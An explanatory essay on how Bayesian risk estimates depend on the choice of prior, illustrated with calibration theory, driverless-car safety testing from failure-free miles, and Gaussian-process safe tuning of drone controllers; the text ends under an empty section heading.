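# Bayesian risk estimates in AI decisions and their dependence on good priors

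## How a Bayesian agent estimates risk, and what the prior does

Bayesian risk estimation estimates the probability that an action will cause harm when nobody is sure how the world works. An agent, which may be a person, a company or an AI system, starts with several rival hypotheses and assigns a probability to each. It uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as observations come in, then averages the chance of harm over all the hypotheses, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. Engineers and AI researchers use this method, or propose to use it, to judge whether a driverless car is fit for the road, which machine settings are safe to try, and when to block an AI system's next action.

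Bayes' rule revises the agent's prior probabilities but does not supply them, so a poor prior can lead to a poor risk estimate. This hardly matters for harms that happen often, because experience soon corrects the prior. But when a harm is rare or has never happened, the estimate can depend almost entirely on the prior.

### From hypotheses to a decision

Take a harm to be a yes-or-no event that the agent is meant to avoid. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data in question. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that the agent then observed. Multiply the two for each hypothesis, divide by the total so that the results add up to one, and the outcome is the *posterior*, the agent's probabilities after the data:

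P(H | data) = P(H) × P(data | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The *posterior predictive risk* is the probability of harm averaged over the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior.

Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses about an action, that it does harm once in 1,000 uses or that it does harm once in 100,000. The agent has used it 1,000 times without harm. The probability of that result is 0.368 under the worse hypothesis and 0.990 under the better one. If the agent began with even odds, the worse hypothesis now has a posterior probability of 27%, and the risk of the next use is 0.27 × 1/1,000 plus 0.73 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 3,600. If it began by giving the worse hypothesis a probability of only 1%, its estimate after the same 1,000 uses is about 1 in 73,000.

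The agent needs to know the stakes to turn the estimate into a decision. Suppose the action brings a benefit B whether or not harm follows, and harm causes a loss L, measured in the same units. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of harm times L is less than B, which means the probability must be below B/L, the *risk threshold*. If B is 1 and L is 10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The agent that began with even odds refuses this action and the agent that began at 1% goes ahead, although both have seen the same evidence and face the same stakes.

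Some designs use the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that still hold a reasonable share of the posterior, instead of the average. This is more cautious, but it still depends on the prior, which helps determine which hypotheses keep a reasonable share.

### A thousand trials without harm

Two hypotheses are too few for most purposes. A more realistic agent allows the rate of harm, call it θ, to be anything between 0 and 1, and spreads its prior over that whole range. The usual choice is a *beta* distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b, whose height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). If the trials are independent and the rate stays fixed, h harms in n trials have a likelihood proportional to θ^h × (1−θ)^(n−h). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with a+h and b+n−h in place of a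 and b. Its average, and so the estimated risk of the next trial, is

(a + h) ÷ (a + b + n)

In this formula, the prior acts like *a* + *b* imaginary trials, *a* of them harmful, that the agent adds to the trials it has observed.

The table shows three agents, each with a different prior. The uniform prior (1, 1) makes every rate equally probable. The prior (0.5, 0.5) comes from a rule by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. The prior (0.01, 1), called the optimistic prior here, puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero. A "clean" trial is one without harm.

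| Prior (a, b) | Risk after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 1 in 10,000 | Risk if trial 1,001 then does harm | Risk after 100 harms in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1 in 1,002 | 9,998 | 1 in 502 | 10.1% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2,002 | 4,999 | 1 in 668 | 10.0% |
| Optimistic (0.01, 1) | 1 in 100,101 | 99 | 1 in 992 | 10.0% |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the agent with the optimistic prior acts after 1,000 clean trials, and it would have acted after 99. The estimates differ by a factor of 100 because no real harms have occurred, so the numerator contains only the imaginary harms from each prior. One real harm would reduce the difference to a factor of two, and a hundred would nearly eliminate it.

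An agent would see 1,000 clean trials about 90% of the time if the failure rate were 1 in 10,000, and about 99% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000. The clean run therefore barely shifts the agent's odds between those two rates, which stay close to its prior odds. The trials are good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, but the agent needs to distinguish between much lower rates. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem when they estimate risk from failure-free miles.

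If the agents repeat the action another 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harm in those repetitions is 50% under the uniform prior, 29% under Jeffreys' and about 0.7% under the optimistic one.

### Calibration, and an agent's opinion of itself

Those figures are forecasts, and a natural way to judge forecasts is to compare them with what happens. A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A risk estimate that fails this standard is hard to defend, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. A weather forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated but of little use to someone deciding which day to spend outdoors.

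*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves a theorem about coherent forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, and learns each day whether it rained. The forecaster is *coherent* if all these probabilities come from one distribution that obeys the laws of probability. A set of test days can be chosen by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew before the outcome, such as the days with a forecast near 30% or the days after a storm. If the set grows without end, then with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution, the difference between the fraction of test days on which it rained and the average forecast for those days converges to zero.

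Tomorrow's forecast is the forecaster's expectation, so its expected error is zero given everything the forecaster knows today. Dawid's proof weights each test day's error by one over the number of test days so far and shows that the running total of these weighted errors has bounded variance. The total therefore converges, which implies that the unweighted average error goes to zero. The proof requires choosing the test days without using their outcomes, because otherwise one could select only the dry days.

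The theorem's weak point is that Dawid computes the "probability one" from the forecaster's own distribution. The theorem therefore shows that a coherent agent is certain of its own long-run calibration, but not that its forecasts will match the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, but Kadane expected that he would soon be proved wrong.

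The certainty can be justified. Dawid also shows that if the data come from one of the hypotheses in a reasonably well-behaved model, and the prior spreads over all of them, the forecasts approach the true probabilities and the agent will be calibrated. All three agents in the table meet these conditions if every trial carries the same fixed rate of harm. But this result holds in the limit, and it holds equally for all three, so it cannot help anyone choose between estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 at trial 1,001.

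If the rate is not fixed, calibration can also look better than it is. Suppose 1% of all trials do harm, but harms cluster, so the trial after a harm does harm half the time. An agent that assumes independent trials will end up forecasting about 1% throughout. That is right over the whole record but fifty times too low on the trials that follow a harm, when a good estimate would matter most. Dawid recommends testing forecasts on the trials that follow a particular outcome, because the overall frequency is a poor check on the model.

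Dawid did not find his theorem reassuring, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Sensible forecasters admit that they might be miscalibrated themselves, but coherent ones must give that possibility probability zero. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, that nothing possible should get probability zero. Adjusting future forecasts to correct for a bad record is also incoherent if the forecaster already had that record when making them. Dawid wondered whether a special prior that accounted for its own track record could avoid the problem, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

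Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for one kind of forecaster, a constructed statistical system such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users never assumed it was infallible, and they modify or discard it when its predictions go wrong. This seems right, but it depends on someone outside the system tracking its errors, and on those errors appearing early enough and doing little enough harm for users to act on them. Neither is a safe assumption when each error causes serious harm.

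Gordon Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turned Dawid's unease into a direct objection ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). An agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, digit by digit, and has to judge whether the whole string has some property, such as being periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. An agent is open-minded if no finite stretch can make it settle the question for good. Belot fools such an agent by showing it digits from a periodic string until it leans towards "periodic", then digits from a non-periodic string until it leans the other way, and repeating this for ever. In a precise topological sense, the strings that make the agent switch for ever are typical, yet the agent gives probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails.

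The same goes for calibration. If the digits record whether it snows, any forecaster will be poorly calibrated on a string where it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Belot shows that every Bayesian forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical strings. He thinks it is reasonable to adopt a method while admitting that it might fail, and he objects that Bayesian rationality rules out admitting this.

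Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the objection depends on an optional axiom. Countable additivity requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, do not think rationality requires this axiom, and an agent who drops it can be as humble as it likes. Suppose an agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis that a string of zeros and ones comes from endless tosses of a fair coin, and one half to the hypothesis that it comes from N tosses followed only by zeros, where every whole number N is equally likely. Each value of N then has probability zero, although N certainly has some value, which countable additivity rules out. Since N is larger than any given number with probability one, every finite sequence is equally probable under both hypotheses. The agent's belief that the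 string ends in zeros therefore stays at one half whatever it sees, and it knows in advance that it will never find out.

That agent is humble, but it learns nothing about its question. The example answers the charge that Bayesian agents must be arrogant, but it doesn't offer a prior that anyone would want for estimating risk. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), set out what they consider the strongest version of Belot's argument and then extend Elga's reply. They also answer a rejoinder by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, who argue that Belot's topological sense of "typical" is an odd guide to what to expect. In a typical string, the proportion of ones never settles down, and an agent who took this sense seriously would have to be nearly sure of that in advance. I think this is a fair criticism of the word, but it doesn't affect the modest point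 that matters for risk, which is that an agent's confidence in its own calibration is not evidence that it is calibrated.

### Where priors come from

If the agent cannot justify its own prior, it needs a principled way to choose one. The oldest method is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one over another. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors but badly for continuous quantities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) shows with an example adapted from Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989).

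A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about their sizes. The probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2 if every length is equally likely. A cube with a side of half a foot has a face area of a quarter of a square foot, so the probability is 1/4 if every area up to one square foot is equally likely. The same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/8 if every volume up to one cubic foot is equally likely.

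Rates of harm have the same problem. If an agent treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the rate being below 1 in 10,000. If it instead treats every order of magnitude between one in a million and one as equally likely, that probability is 1 in 3.

Later recipes try to produce the same prior however the quantity is expressed. Jeffreys' rule achieves this by weighting each value of the quantity by how strongly a small change in that value would affect the data. For a fixed number of yes-or-no trials, it yields the (0.5, 0.5) prior. If the experimenter had instead planned to stop at the first harm, it would yield a different prior for the same unknown rate. The physicist E. T. Jaynes favoured maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution compatible with what the agent knows. With finitely many possibilities and no other knowledge,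 this is the same as indifference. With infinitely many, the agent must add some further constraint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory for doing so.

Jaynes also asked that equivalent versions of a problem get equivalent answers. Van Fraassen derives in a note that, for a positive quantity with no natural scale, this means giving equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 1 to 10 gets as much weight as the range from 10 to 100. Length, area and volume then give the same answer. But a range that reaches down to zero contains infinitely many such ratios, so someone has to choose a lower limit. If the agent acts only when the estimated risk is below 1 in 10,000, this choice can decide whether it acts. After 1,000 clean trials, a lower limit of one in a million gives an estimate of about 1 in 6,300, and the agent refuses to act. A lower limit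 of one in a trillion gives about 1 in 20,000, and it acts. The agent's trials provide no evidence about which limit is right. The optimistic prior in the table is very nearly this equal-ratio prior, so it can't be dismissed as a trick for getting a low number.

The remaining sources are past data and judgement. Records of similar actions are usually the best source, but someone must decide which actions count as similar. Judgement can draw on knowledge that no formula contains, but it also reflects the errors of whoever makes it.

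### Four defects

People who speak of a "bad prior" may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Data can correct a prior that gives the truth too little weight, but harm may occur while the agent learns. Suppose the earlier agent with two hypotheses faces an action that harms once in 1,000 uses, but initially gives this hypothesis a probability of one in a million. Each harm multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 100, and each trial without harm lowers them slightly. On average, the agent needs about 3,800 trials, and close to four harms, before it thinks the truth as likely as not. Eventual correction therefore offers little protection if a single harm would be a catastrophe.

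If a prior gives the truth zero weight, no data can correct it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. An agent that rules out every harm rate above 1 in 10,000 can see 100 harms in 1,000 trials and still estimate the risk of harm on the next trial at no more than 1 in 10,000. (For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so the prior must instead give weight to the values close to the truth.) Even giving some weight to every region is not always enough. Belot reports results by the statistician David Freedman showing that this guarantees convergence to the truth when a trial has finitely many possible outcomes, but that when it has infinitely many, the agent can still grow ever more certain of something false.

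A prior can also leave out the true hypothesis because nobody thought of it. The *hypothesis class* is the full set of hypotheses to which the prior gives any weight, and *realizability* is the assumption that the true one is among them. Failure of this assumption is called *misspecification*. Omitting a hypothesis has the same effect on the calculation as giving it zero weight, but it is harder to fix, because nobody can raise the weight of a hypothesis they haven't written down. Suppose an action does harm one time in ten in fog and never in clear weather, but the agent considers only hypotheses in which the rate of harm is the same in all weather. With a uniform prior over those rates, it estimates a risk of about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clear days and about 1 in a million after a million. The extra data makes its estimate for the first foggy morning worse, since the true risk that day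 is still one in ten.

The last defect is that there may be no good reason to prefer one prior over the others. None of the three in the table is absurd, each puts some weight near every rate, and 1,000 clean trials give no reason to choose one over another. Critics of the principle of indifference conclude that an ignorant agent should not commit to a single number. It could keep all three priors and report an interval, in this case from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, which contains the threshold of 1 in 10,000.

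## Driverless cars: estimating a failure rate when no failure has been seen

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. As with the 1,000 clean trials earlier, a million miles without a death would barely help to distinguish a driverless fleet with that death rate from one ten times as dangerous. Safer cars provide less data for estimating the death rate because they are involved in fewer deaths.

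### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far a fleet would have to go to prove itself by driving alone. Let F be the probability of a fatal failure on any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of n clean miles is (1−F)^n. The test should be long enough that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass it only 5% of the time:

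(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. Testing the injury rate takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the formula requires fewer than 4 million miles without an injury.

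The 95% here is a classical confidence level, which describes how often an unsafe fleet would fail the test. It isn't the probability that this particular fleet is safe, which requires a prior. An assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely will, after 275 million failure-free miles, be 95% sure that the rate is below the human one. This matches the classical figure, but another prior would give a different probability.

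Engineers met this problem in aircraft software long before they met it in cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their prior is a gamma distribution, which does for rates per hour what the beta distribution does for rates per trial. Its two numbers act like *a* imaginary failures in *b* imaginary hours. The clean run adds t₀ to the imaginary hours, and the chance of surviving another t hours is

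((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 makes every rate equally likely, and the formula becomes t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. An assessor who starts from this prior should therefore give a program only an even chance of running as long again without failing, however long it has already run. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, the assessor should put the chance of a death in the next 275 million at one half.

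Ignorance can also be represented by Jeffreys' prior, which sets a = 1/2 and gives a 71% chance of surviving for as long again as the system has already run without failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the choice of ignorance prior is debatable, but they point out that changing it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The usual requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. With the flat prior, an assessor would need to see a billion hours without failure, or over 100,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. Jeffreys' prior cuts that to a third. If testers can run a program for only 1,000 hours and want a median time to failure of a million hours, they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before they start.

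### Conservative Bayesian inference

When no failure has been seen, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on the prior, and few assessors can justify a full prior distribution. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in ten million, but no view about how the remaining 10% is spread over higher rates. Filling that gap with a convenient distribution adds beliefs the engineer never held, and these may be optimistic.

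Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only beliefs that the assessor can defend. An early paper on the method, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), starts with an expert's claim about a system's probability of failure and the expert's degree of confidence in that claim. The method then takes the worst result given by any prior consistent with this stated belief.

Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to the failure rate being at most ε, and specifies nothing else about the prior. The fleet then drives n miles without failing. The assessor's updated probability that the rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε, is a fraction. Its numerator adds up the prior probability of each rate up to p, multiplied by the chance of driving n miles without a failure at that rate. Its denominator is the same sum over all possible rates.

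Imagine an adversary who arranges the prior to make this fraction as small as possible. The weight θ has to go somewhere between 0 and ε. The adversary puts all of it at ε, where a clean run is least likely and the weight counts for least. The other 1−θ can go anywhere above ε. Placing any of it between ε and p would add to the top of the fraction, so it all goes above p, and as close to p as possible, because a worse rate would fit the clean run less well and lose more of its weight. The worst prior therefore has just two points, and the confidence that survives is

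θ(1−ε)^n ÷ [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n]

If ε is 1 in 10 million, p is 1 in a million and n is 3 million miles, the chance of a clean run is 0.741 at ε and 0.050 at p. The clean miles therefore multiply the assessor's odds on ε over p by about 15. The last column of the table applies the formula to deaths, with p set to the 2013 human rate and ε to a tenth of it.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence after 3 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% | Clean miles needed for 95%, deaths |
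|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 62% | 5.7 million | 524 million |
| 0.5 | 94% | 3.3 million | 300 million |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.8 million | 76 million |
| 0.95 | Over 99% | None | None |

No amount of driving helps an assessor with θ = 0, because the adversary can then put the entire prior just above p. An assessor with θ = 0.5, who thinks it as likely as not that the cars are ten times safer than people, needs 300 million clean miles. That is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, even though their figure assumes no such opinion, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor leaves unspecified. In this example, θ has to exceed about 0.56 before the method requires less driving than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

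The formula holds only while there are no failures. After one failure, the adversary can move the weight θ from ε to a rate of exactly zero. A fleet that never fails could not have produced the failure, so that weight vanishes, and confidence that the rate is below p falls to zero whatever θ was. To get a confidence above zero, the assessor has to make a further assumption, such as a lowest believable failure rate. With θ = 0.5 and a lowest rate of one in a billion, one failure in the 3 million miles leaves a confidence of only about 2%. I doubt that many engineers would accept this as a fair reading of one failure, but it shows how much a single failure can reduce the confidence gained from a failure-free record.

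In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn, working with the Centre for Software Reliability in London, applied a new variant of the method to driverless cars. They agreed that road testing alone takes an infeasible number of miles, but objected that earlier analyses had ignored everything known before the test. They found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety. A sequel, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), added further theorems, reached the same conclusion and set extra conditions for applying the method to cars. The table also shows that a strong prior greatly reduces the driving required, while a middling one does not reduce it at all.

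*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the assumption that miles are independent by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. This matters for cars that share one program, since a road layout that causes one to fail may cause the next to fail. Suppose half of all failures lead straight to another. Failures then come in bursts that average two, so for the same overall rate there are half as many bursts, and a long clean run is more likely to happen by luck. In the example with θ = 0.5, confidence after 3 million clean miles falls from 94% to about 79%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method further, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*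 (2026) extends it to address the fidelity of the driving data.

### What could justify the prior

Conservative Bayesian inference has the advantage of reducing the prior to one number that people can debate. But someone still has to justify that number, and the conclusion depends mostly on it when the failures being estimated are deaths.

A developer's record is the obvious source for θ. Littlewood and Strigini ask how far to trust a new product if the same development method has succeeded n times out of n. If we start from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n+1) ÷ (n+2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92%, and a θ of that size would cut the test for deaths to about 56 million miles. But each of the ten earlier products would count as a success only if somebody had shown that it was ten times safer than human drivers, which is harder to establish than the claim now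 in question. The old products would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how closely two pieces of software resemble each other. They did not think that anyone could usually justify the strong priors that such arguments need.

The car also changes during the test. When engineers fix a fault they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, therefore requires that the test miles come from the same version of the software as the claim. At the 4 million miles a week that the largest American robotaxi fleet drives, 275 million miles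 takes about 16 months, and few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long.

Zhao and colleagues tried to get around this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's history of failures and fixes. They fitted the models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars, and concluded that the models could help in planning tests, once checked for accuracy and recalibrated. This limited use is appropriate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that reliability need not improve steadily, so a good trend cannot replace road miles driven with the new version of the software.

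Roads vary, just as software does. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May. Tens of millions of failure-free miles on city streets had provided almost no information about how the cars would handle a closed freeway ramp. An assessor who pools all miles as if every road carried the same risk makes the same mistake as the agent that drew conclusions about fog from clear days.

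### The fleet's record on injuries

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no company had driven enough miles to draw any conclusions about injuries, let alone deaths. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published comparison with human drivers covers five urban areas, excludes freeways, and counts every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault. The benchmark is the human crash rate in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

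| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

For injuries of any kind, the prior no longer matters much. The rates imply about 183 such crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000. A sceptic whose prior is worth 100 million imaginary miles at the human crash rate would still estimate a reduction of about 60% after adding the real miles. The same prior leaves a reduction of about 69% for serious injuries and deaths, although that figure rests on only about three crashes where 58 were expected. Waymo's estimate of the reduction in serious-injury crashes has also been fairly stable, at 85% after 56.7 million miles and 92% after 170 million.

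The remaining uncertainty about injuries comes mostly from measurement. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the estimated reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, a far larger change than any reasonable choice of prior would now make. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, based on about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figure for police-reportable crashes varies widely by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

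A failure rate doesn't capture every sense of "safe". *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to judging cars by net failure rates alone, because a low average can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

### The fleet's record on deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, from late summer 2026, lists only three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, none considered the Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymos, one standing in traffic and one slowing to turn. In the third, a driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw him into the side of another empty Waymo.

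Whether this is a good record depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's injury figures include crashes regardless of fault. Counted that way, there have been three fatal crashes in roughly 300 million miles, if the fleet kept up its spring pace through August. That is about 1 per 100 million miles, close to the national death rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. The comparison is rough, since the national figure counts deaths instead of vehicles and includes freeways. Three events are also too few to show whether the cars reduce deaths, because they are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100 million.

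An assessor could instead count only the deaths that a Waymo caused, of which there are none so far. The human benchmark must then include only the fatal crashes that human drivers cause. This example assumes that the benchmark is half of 1.09 and that the assessor's θ is the prior probability that the cars do ten times better than that. After 300 million miles without a death caused by the cars, conservative Bayesian inference gives a confidence of 33% that they beat the benchmark if θ was 0.1, 81% if it was 0.5 and 98% if it was 0.9. The conclusion about deaths can therefore depend largely on the prior even when a fleet has hundreds fewer injury crashes than human drivers would.

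The injury record is the best available evidence for θ and should raise it. How much depends on whether deaths fall in proportion to injuries, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it, presumably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. Two of the three fatal collisions were rear-end crashes.

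## Tuning machines safely: Gaussian-process priors and their safety guarantees

A driverless fleet builds up its record by repeating the same behaviour, but an engineer tuning a machine changes its behaviour with every trial, so the next setting usually has no record. A drone's controller, for example, has *gains*, numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error in position. Good gains make the drone fly fast and smoothly, and bad ones crash it. Engineers want an algorithm that finds the best gains by testing them on the real drone, without ever trying a setting that breaks a safety limit. The algorithm has to judge each new setting from the ones it has already tried, and its prior determines how far it generalises from those results.

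### A prior over functions

The unknown is a function f that gives the machine's performance at each setting. A setting is safe if its performance is at least h, the safety limit. The usual prior is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution. It is defined mainly by its *kernel*, a formula for the covariance between the values at two settings. Most kernels give nearby settings a high correlation and distant ones almost none, and a *length-scale* sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Choosing a long length-scale means assuming that performance changes slowly as the settings change.

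Suppose a controller has one gain, the limit h is 0, and the prior gives performance a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every gain. The engineer has run the machine at gain 10 and measured a performance of 2, with negligible noise. If another gain has a correlation of ρ with gain 10, Bayes' rule gives its performance a normal posterior with

mean μ = 2ρ and standard deviation σ = √(1 − ρ²)

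The algorithm then computes a lower bound, μ − βσ, and allows the new gain only if this bound is at least h. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious. The table uses a common kernel, the squared exponential, with its length-scale set so that gains one unit apart have a correlation of 0.9.

| Gain | Correlation with gain 10 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 5 |
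|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 0.23 | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.38 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −2.46 |

Gain 11 passes with β = 2 but fails with β = 5. The larger β forces the algorithm to take smaller steps but doesn't end the search, because gain 10.5 still passes, and a measurement there would cut the standard deviation at gain 11 from 0.44 to 0.07.

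### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this test into an algorithm called SafeOpt. The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe. In its simplest version, the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the measurements so far, and compute μ and σ for every setting on a grid.
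2. Count a setting as safe if μ − βσ is at least h.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best (their upper bound, μ + βσ, is at least as high as the best lower bound) and those where a good result would make new settings count as safe.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds, and add the result to the data.

The original version has a stricter second step. It counts a new setting as safe only if the safe set already contains a setting whose lower bound, minus the steepest possible drop over the distance between the two, is still at least h. Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on film recommendations and spinal cord stimulation therapy.

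Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tested SafeOpt on a real, small four-rotor drone. They dropped the steepest-drop rule, which they saw as one more number to tune, and used the simple version with β = 2. The algorithm chose two gains from a grid of 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. The team set the length-scale to 0.05, on a grid 0.7 wide in each direction, because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to alter performance greatly. After 30 experiments the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, without trying any unsafe combinations. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety test, would have started with a combination that makes the drone unstable.

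### Where the guarantee comes from

If the prior is right, the true performance at any one setting lies above μ − 2σ with 97.7% probability. But the risk accumulates over repeated experiments. If each of 30 experiments had an independent 2.3% chance of breaking the limit, the chance of at least one failure would be 50%. SafeOpt therefore needs bounds that hold at every setting and every step at once.

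SafeOpt also needs its uncertainty bounds to hold for the particular machine being tuned. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that a Gaussian process is a Bayesian model, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee is frequentist. The guarantee covers the machine's one fixed performance function, and the only randomness comes from noisy measurements. Bounds that hold only on average over the functions in the prior would not be enough.

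The proof of such a guarantee uses a second object that comes with every kernel, a family of functions called its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. Its members are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, each centred on some setting and scaled up or down, together with the limits of such sums. Each function in the family has an *RKHS norm*, a single number that is large if the function is tall or changes sharply over short distances. If the norm of f is at most B, the bounds hold everywhere and at every step, with whatever probability the user asks for, when

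β = B + an allowance for noise

The allowance grows with the number of measurements and with the required probability. The example has no noise, so β equals B, and choosing β = 5 means assuming that the norm is at most 5.

The smoothest curve through the measurement at gain 10 has a norm of 2 and a value of 1.8 at gain 11. But a curve with a norm of 4.8 can pass through the same measurement and drop to −0.1 at gain 11, below the limit. If the second curve is the true one, an engineer who assumed a norm of at most 2 would allow gain 11 and break the limit on the first attempt.

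The bound B therefore works like a prior that gives zero weight to every rougher function, and the guarantee depends on f satisfying that bound, which is a form of realizability. Measurements can't confirm that B is high enough, because f may change sharply at points not yet measured, though they can show that B is too low if no function within the bound fits them.

### When the bound is a guess

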